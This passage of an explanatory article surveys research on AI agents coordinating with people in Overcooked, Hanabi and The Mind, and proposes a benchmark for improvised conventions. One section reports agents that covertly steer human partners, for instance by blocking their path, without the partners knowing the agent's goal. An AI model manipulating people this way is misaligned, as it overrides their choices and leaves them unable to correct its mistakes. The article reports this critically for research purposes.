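People's abilities were even harder to infer. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people, who played under restrictions on what they could do. The players' actions often matched none of the agent's plans, so the agent discarded nearly all its guesses about their abilities. A second version of the method therefore compares each game with up to 50 plans for each combination of abilities and keeps the combination if any plan fits.

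| What the person could not do | Abilities misjudged, one plan | Abilities misjudged, many plans |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| Chop or deliver | 75% | 39% |
| Handle plates or deliver | 46% | 27% |

The second version is clearly better, but it still gets roughly three or four abilities in ten wrong, compared with five for a coin toss. The researchers ran both versions on recordings, so no person worked with an agent using these estimates. An agent shouldn't yet give up on a convention just because a method like this suggests a person can't use it.

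### Steering people who don't know it

An agent can also change what people do by rearranging the task around them. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to play Overcooked using only recordings of pairs of people playing it. They gave the agents goals the recorded players hadn't had. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes.

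The agent learned to leave a plate near its partner and go for more ingredients. In one game, the human dropped an onion to take the plate and serve the soup. None of the recordings showed anyone passing a plate to get a partner to deliver, but some showed a player putting a plate on a counter, and others showed a player picking up a nearby plate. The training method can combine these actions because it estimates how much reward each one eventually leads to. Picking up a plate leads to a delivery, so a plate within the human's reach is valuable, and so is putting one there.

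Ten people played with these agents without knowing about the double points. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams averaged about 220 points in the delivery game, roughly 50 per cent more than with the next best method. In the tomato game they averaged about 165, around twice what other teams scored.

In a second experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from her recent behaviour. If she seemed to be going for onions, it stood in her way, and once she turned to tomatoes, it went back to its own work. With people, the agent that estimated strategy scored best, and its scores rose during the game. To check that the gain came from changes in what people did, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted partner who always picked onions, and all the agents scored about the same.

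Micah Carroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley who did not take part, told Science News Explores that blocking someone may be fine in a video game, but he worries about an AI that blocks people's access to places or information because it thinks it knows best. Hong and colleagues also warn that an agent with the wrong goal could make people perform worse. An agent that was mistaken about the tomato bonus would have kept people from the onions just as effectively. People who don't know the agent's goal can't tell it that it has made a mistake.

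The agent can propose a strategy openly. Carroll contrasts an AI that argues for a strategy with one that forces it on him. An agent that says "tomato soups earn double, so shall we leave the onions?" gives its partner the information she lacks and lets her refuse. She might simply comply, as people did with the robot's commands in the table task, but she can at least check the claim about tomatoes against the score.

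An agent also has to do what it says. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The study found that cooperation needed a chance to agree on a rule and an agent whose behaviour matched its words. Partners who share every payoff have less reason to distrust each other, but an agent that proposes one convention and then uses another would still confuse its partner.

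Asking also often loses the team less than a silent probe does. With ten rounds left in the two-convention game, a partner who agrees at once raises the total from 60 to 100. If she declines, the team loses only the time it took to ask. If that time is worth one point, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she will agree is above one in 40, compared with one in six for the silent probe. In Hanabi, the rules don't allow the question, so the agent still has to probe with its moves.

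## How can this adaptivity be tested?

Developers usually judge a cooperative agent by its average score with copies of itself, with strangers or with people. But two agents can reach the same average even if one works out what its partner's signals mean and the other plays so cautiously that it hardly needs them.

### What a score leaves out

When an agent's score drops in cross-play, it probably relied on a private convention. As Fukushima and Puphal point out, the drop doesn't show what that convention was, when the agent used it or whether people use it too.

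A good cross-play score is mainly evidence that an agent cooperates well with similar partners, because researchers usually measure it by pairing agents trained with the same code from different random starting weights. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested whether this makes cross-play too easy. It varied details of the code that would likely differ between independent teams. Agents from different versions of the code cooperated about as well as agents from the same version. The check covered only one game, Yokai, and one training method, Other-Play.

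Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Few-shot Coordination* that Off-Belief agents played Hanabi well with one another but poorly with agents trained by a different method, ordinary self-play. The Off-Belief agents needed millions of further interactions to adapt to these partners, and a much simpler kind of agent usually adapted just as fast. Playing well with a new partner at first is evidently a separate ability from learning from that partner.

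To measure the learning, Nekoei and colleagues propose adaptation regret:

regret = Σ (best possible score with this partner − agent's score)

The sum covers every game during the adaptation period. Subtracting the agent's score from the best possible score with that partner makes comparisons between partners fairer, because no agent can score well with some partners. An agent that scores 12 with a partner who allows at most 13 has adapted better than one that scores 15 with a partner who allows at most 24.

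But a single total still doesn't show whether or when an agent learned. An agent that loses three points in each of ten games has a regret of 30. An agent that loses 15 points in each of the first two games and none in the next eight has the same regret, even though only this second agent has learned how its partner plays.

### The convention gap

In Hanabi, researchers can look for conventions in the moves themselves. Each time someone plays a card, Fukushima and colleagues calculate how likely it is to fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Over many plays,

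convention gap = average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate

Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5, and the other cards in the hand arrived after those hints. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3, so the card fits only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player can count the copies she hasn't seen:

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies unseen | Does it fit? |
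|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight unseen copies don't fit, so the predicted failure rate is 62.5 per cent. If players failed on only 10 per cent of such plays, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

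Fukushima's team proves that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- the shuffle is fair;
- the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal;
- the player acts only on what the game has shown her.

A partner meets the second condition if he picks one of her cards at random and names its colour, but not if he picks out playable cards, because his choice then tells her more than the colour. So if the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a gap other than zero means the partner's choices carried extra information. When the researchers simulated more than two million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

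They then applied the measure to recorded games between people, games between a person and one of three AI partners, and simulated games between rule-based agents. The three AI partners, called Outer, Intentional and Full, came from an earlier study. Outer gives hints that tell the person something they don't know. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

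| Who played the card | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based agents with one another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People who played with other people used more than the literal meaning of the hints. If they had always played the card that looked safest by the count, they would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, three times as often as they did.

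People took nominally similar risks with the three AI partners but had very different results. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between nominal risk and results with Full, so the difference was not just due to different people playing with each partner. The information in the partner's hints made a large difference, but the data don't show how people came to use it. They may have learned how Full gives hints, or they may already have had a habit that happened to suit Full, such as playing whatever card a hint points to.

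The gap also rose with each level of Off-Belief agent. It was 1.6 percentage points at level 1, where the agent interprets earlier moves almost literally, and 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 points at levels 2 to 5. From level 2 on, the agents played cards that looked increasingly risky, but their observed failure rate stayed at 2 to 3 per cent.

### How far to trust the gap

A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 percentage points, and 15.4 per cent of them failed. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card unless the hints guaranteed that it would fit, so they had a gap of zero and almost never failed. The rule-based agents' gap was small for a similar reason, since 82 per cent of their plays were certain to succeed.

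Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When people with an AI partner played a card that no hint had touched, they failed 84 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 72 per cent. They may have seen a signal where the AI had sent none. The AI may also have tended to point out the playable cards, which would have made the cards it left alone worse than average.

Two people made 53 per cent of the human plays with AI partners, but giving each person equal weight reduced the overall gap for those games only from 16.4 to 14.6 percentage points. The games between people came from the platform whose community publishes the H-Group conventions, so they show only what trained players do.

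The main difficulty in testing for improvised conventions is that the gap includes everything partners share, however they came to share it. In the same games between people, Fukushima and Puphal found a gap of 23.6 percentage points for pairs with one recorded game together and 26.6 for pairs with five or more, so most of the gap was evidently there from the start. To detect a new convention, a researcher would have to track one signal and check whether the gap on the plays it prompts grows as the pair keeps using it.

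### Which hints carry the gap

Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays by situation and found that three-quarters of the level 5 agents' gap came from playing a card immediately after a partner hinted its colour. A literal reader would expect 41 per cent of these plays to fail, but only 0.8 per cent did. People had almost the same gap in this situation, though it came up less often for them.

The difference between people and agents was largest for indirect hints, such as the H-Group's finesse. In 193 plays, a person saw a colour hint on one card and immediately played another that no hint had touched. The predicted failure rate for these plays was 69.6 per cent and the observed rate was 5.7 per cent, a gap of 64 percentage points. Level 5 agents rarely made such plays, and when they did, the gap was only about 6 points.

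The researchers suggest that this comes from how Off-Belief agents learn. If no lower level uses a hint on one card to prompt the play of another, the higher levels have no such meaning to build on. The blue hint for "discard your oldest card" also refers to a card other than the ones it touches, so a test of improvised conventions should include signals of this kind.

The researchers also blocked certain plays to see how much the conventions affected the score. When they stopped level 5 agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents often played the card a turn later, and these delayed plays were still very successful. When the researchers stopped them from ever playing a card known only by its colour hints, the score fell by 5.8 points.

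Blocking any common play disrupts a game, so the researchers compared each block with a random one that stopped equally many plays. Blocking the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, but the matching random block lowered it by 0.27. When they blocked the eight largest contributors one at a time, the losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. A small loss after removing one signal is therefore poor evidence that an agent wasn't using it, because the agent may have found another way to convey the same information.

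An agent can also interpret its partner's actions using conventions the partner doesn't follow. A level 5 agent's immediate plays failed about 1 per cent of the time after a colour hint from another level 5 agent, but 13.3 per cent of the time after one from a level 1 agent. This mixed pair averaged 19.3 points, while two level 1 agents averaged 21.1. The level 5 agent relied so heavily on its own conventions that it was a worse partner for the level 1 agent than another level 1 agent, which had hardly any conventions.

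### Testing with imitated people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use human proxies. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four of them for a public Hanabi competition, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They used 147,621 games from the H-Group's platform and trained each proxy in two steps:

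1. A model learns to predict the move that a person made in each position.
2. The model improves by playing with copies of itself, with a penalty for departing from what it learned in step 1.

In step 2, training minimises

(1 − λ) × (ordinary self-play loss) + λ × KL(imitation model ‖ proxy)

A larger λ keeps the proxy closer to human play. The extra step is necessary because pure imitation breaks down in positions that people rarely reach. When the three-player imitation models played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in about 71 per cent of games, compared with 0.3 per cent for the finished proxies.

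In two-player games that the proxies had not seen, their first choice matched the person's move 63 per cent of the time, and their four most likely moves included it 95 per cent of the time. They also gave hints about as often as people did. Competitors never receive the proxies. They register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games over the internet, which makes it hard to tune an agent to these partners.

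| Agent | Average score with the two-player proxies |
|---|---|
| The proxies with each other | 22.8 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 21.0 |
| Best response to a model of human play | 19.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the H-Group conventions in its prompt | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 and played only 100 games, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The Off-Belief result shows how much scores depend on the proxy, since level 4 agents averaged only 16.8 with the one Hu and colleagues used.

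The competition measures how well an agent fits in with players who already share a taught system. The proxies react to their partner's actions in the current game, but their weights don't change, and nothing in their training encourages them to invent a signal. Dizdarević and colleagues note that the proxies still need validation in games with real people.

To see what imitation preserves, Fukushima and Puphal trained a model on 1,700 of the competition's public games, without the self-play step, and paired it with a level 5 agent. In the most common situation, when the partner had just hinted the colour of the newest card, the model's gap was 60 percentage points, about as large as level 5's. When the hint was on a different card, its gap was −6 points, compared with 61 for people. The model rarely played its newest card when that card had no hint, and 95.5 per cent of those plays failed.

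An equally small model that imitated level 5 agents kept most of their habits, so the small amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Each play the human imitation lost makes up only about 1 per cent of the human data. The competition's proxies learned from far more games and may have kept more of these plays, but the researchers did not measure this. An improvised convention is rarer still, so a proxy that learned from the average of many players is a poor partner for testing whether an agent can pick one up.

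### Testing particular situations

An average can also hide failures in rare situations. To find such failures, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit tests from software engineering, in which a programmer writes down an unusual input and the correct output. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, they put Overcooked agents into specific situations and checked how the agents behaved.

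| What the test requires | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with an unusual kitchen | An onion that the agent needs is lying on a counter | Pick it up |
| Coping with a particular partner | The agent is in its partner's way | Move aside |
| Remembering what the partner did | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's jobs |

None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent on the tests. Which training methods seemed to help also depended on whether agents were judged by the tests or by their average reward. When agents started their practice games from situations recorded in human play, they passed more of the tests, but their average reward with simulated partners stayed the same or fell.

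These scores are from 2021 and don't describe current agents, but the method is still useful. Its weakness here is that Knott and colleagues left out situations in which the correct response was ambiguous, which are the ones conventions exist to settle. If the partner's hands are empty, for instance, the agent could reasonably fetch either a dish or an onion, depending on how the partner likes to play. A test could include such situations by giving the pair some history first. If the partner has fetched the dish in each of the last five rounds, the agent should now fetch an onion.

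Giving an agent a history doesn't guarantee that a test measures memory. A hand-designed agent with almost no memory passed 75 per cent of the memory tests, more than the trained agents, which did have memory. Testers therefore need to check that the agent would have acted differently without the history.

### Finding out who adapted

When a team improves, either partner may have changed. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) addresses this problem by specifying the rules one partner follows. The study uses The Mind, a game in which two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's cards is how long that partner waits before playing.

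The players therefore need a shared tempo. At half a second per number, a player whose lowest card is 40 waits ten seconds after someone plays a 20. Some of the scripted partners kept this tempo throughout. Others adjusted it after each card:

new tempo = 0.7 × old tempo + 0.3 × tempo just observed

If such a partner starts at 0.5 seconds per number and sees a card arrive at a rate of one second per number, it slows to 0.65 seconds per number. Some partners waited in strict proportion to the gap between cards, while others treated the player's silence as evidence that he held a high card.

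In the study, 150 people each played one game with one partner. Yang and colleagues attributed each error to whoever played too early and compared the first third of that player's cards with the last third. The table covers the partners that adjusted their tempo.

| Player | Scripted partner | Player's error rate, first third | Player's error rate, last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Waits in proportion | 18.8% | 12.6% |
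| GPT-6 | Waits in proportion | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| People | Treats silence as evidence | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 | Treats silence as evidence | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The error rates of the people's partners changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the people must have done most of the adapting. GPT-6 made fewer errors than people throughout, but it adapted less. The comparison isn't entirely even, because GPT-6 had less room to improve and played fewer games. Still, an average score would have ranked GPT-6 first and hidden that people were learning more about their partner.

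### A proposal for a test of improvised conventions

In none of these tests does a partner invent a signal partway through. The design below is a proposal for one that does, combining the scripted partners of The Mind, the hidden partners of the Hanabi competition and the specific situations of the Overcooked tests. It would run as follows:

1. The developers finish training their agent and submit it. The organisers then choose a convention at random, such as "a blue hint means discard your oldest card".
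2. A scripted partner plays by the standard convention for a while, then starts using the new signal whenever it applies.
3. The new convention is better than the standard one, equally good or worse. The organisers establish this beforehand by letting two players who know both conventions use each of them on the same decks.
4. The partner is either rigid, and never changes, or willing, and switches with a set probability after each disagreement.
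5. Halfway through, either the signal changes its meaning or a newcomer who knows only the standard convention replaces the partner.

The three values, two attitudes and two later changes make 12 conditions. The organisers should keep some kinds of rule secret, such as signals about "the card that no hint has touched", because a developer could train an agent on every simple pairing of a hint with a card. They should also vary how readily the willing partners switch, because the hand-written partners that Sriraman and colleagues used switched at the first probe.

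The change of meaning tests whether an agent can unlearn. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the agent came to prefer the new meaning of "blue" after two hints. Suppose it sees eight more such hints, and then the woman goes back to the standard meaning. If each hint now favours the standard meaning by a factor of 4.5, the agent needs nine hints to prefer that meaning again. An agent that allows for change, for instance by giving recent hints more weight, would switch back sooner.

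In a thirteenth condition, the control, the partner has no private convention and chooses at random between equally good hints, so any pattern in its hints is a coincidence.

### What to measure

*Uses before adoption* is the number of times the partner uses the signal before the agent responds correctly three times in a row. Positions in which the agent would have made the same move anyway should not count. Many Hanabi players discard their oldest card by default, so an agent could seem to follow the blue hint without using it. The organisers can check for this by rerunning the agent from the same position with the signal's earlier uses removed from its record.

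*Retention* is the share of correct responses after a break, both later in the same game and at the start of the next one with the same partner. The agent should stop using the private signal when a newcomer arrives, so the organisers should also count how often it keeps using it.

*False conventions* are those the agent infers from the control partner's random choices. Suppose an agent checks for ten patterns, each with a 10 per cent chance of fitting any one hint. The chance that at least one pattern fits both of the first two hints is about 10 per cent, and the chance that one fits all of the first three is about 1 per cent. An agent that adopts a convention after two matching hints will therefore adopt a false one in about a tenth of the control games. A test that reported the speed of adoption without this figure would favour agents that adopt conventions on too little evidence.

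*Score lost* is adaptation regret relative to an informed agent that knows the partner's convention from the start and whether she will change it. The organisers should report it for each round so that readers can distinguish an agent that learns from one that only starts well. They should also report how much scores vary between partners, as Biswas and colleagues did.

*Success in steering* is the share of willing partners with a worse convention who end up using the better one. Tests should also measure failures, both the rounds the agent wastes on rigid partners and the cases where it talks or pushes someone out of a convention at least as good as its own.

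*Human ratings* would come after the simulated tests, much as Ahmad and colleagues tested their agent with a proxy before they recruited players. Each person could invent a signal during the game and privately write down its meaning before using it, so that researchers know which response is correct. Afterwards, people would rate whether the agent understood the signal, whether they felt pressed to give the signal up and whether they would want to play with the agent again. If one agent adopts 60 per cent of people's signals and another adopts 80 per cent, a study needs about 80 people per agent to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

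### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a simplified version of the test lasts ten rounds. A match on the partner's own convention earns 5 points, a match on the standard one earns 10, and a mismatch earns nothing. The partner chooses first in each round. A partner who is willing to switch adopts the standard convention after two mismatches in a row.

One agent, the quick adopter, switches to its partner's invented convention after a single mismatch. The other, the standard-keeper, always uses the standard convention. When paired with the control partner, who also uses the standard convention, the quick adopter mistakes a coincidence for a private signal and loses one round.

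| | Quick adopter | Standard-keeper | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a rigid partner | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| Score with a willing partner | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| Score with the control partner | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average score** | **60** | **60** | **77** |
| Uses before adoption | 1 | Never adopts | – |
| False conventions | 1 | 0 | – |
| Willing partners steered | None | All | – |

The two agents would rank equally on a leaderboard. But someone who can't or won't change her convention would get nothing done with the agent that keeps to the standard one, while someone who would gladly have changed hers would lose almost half of her possible score with the agent that quickly adopts it.

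The detailed results also suggest how to improve both agents. An agent that used the standard convention for two rounds, and then adopted the convention of any partner who had not switched, would score 40, 80 and 100, an average of 73.
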